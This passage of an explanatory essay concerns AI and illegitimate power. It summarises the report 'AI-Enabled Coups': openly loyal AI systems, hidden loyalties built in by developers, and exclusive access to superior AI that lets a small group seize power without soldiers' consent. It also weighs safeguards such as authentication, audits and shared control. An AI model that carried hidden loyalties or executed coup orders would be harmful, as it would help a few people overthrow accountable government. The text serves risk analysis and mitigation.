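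The history of genocide is a strong reason not to assume that people will refuse to help. But the Observatory's argument begins with the AI system already in control. Authentication, closed channels and separate evidence are meant to prevent that, and the argument doesn't show that they would fail.

### Coups without soldiers' consent

A different danger is that a small group could use AI to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar and published by the research organisation Forethought, examines how this could happen. Coup leaders have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. In August 1991, for example, members of an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed after three days. If machines did the soldiers' work, coup leaders would no longer need the soldiers' consent.

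Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three main risks. Leaders could deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to them, developers could build in a hidden loyalty, or a small group could gain exclusive access to much more capable AI than anyone else has. In the first case, a head of state who already has lawful command of the armed forces could order these systems to act against the government's opponents.

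Most safeguards against deception would not stop such an order. Authentication and a check by a second route would both confirm that it was genuine, and the closed channel would carry it. Human soldiers could still recognise the order as illegal and refuse, but a machine would carry it out unless engineers had designed it not to.

This is an argument about possible futures, not a forecast or an experiment. It depends on armed forces having enough machines to replace the soldiers a coup would need. Mechanics could still refuse to service them, but a coup can succeed or fail before the machines run out of fuel and ammunition.

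To reduce the danger, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against AI systems helping with coups, audits to find hidden loyalties, and shared control of the most powerful systems. Shared control would restore some of the protection that soldiers' consent now provides, as long as the people who share control don't all depend on the same leader. For an uncrewed weapon, an assessor should therefore check who besides the commander must approve an order before the weapon carries it out, and whether that person could refuse without losing their job.
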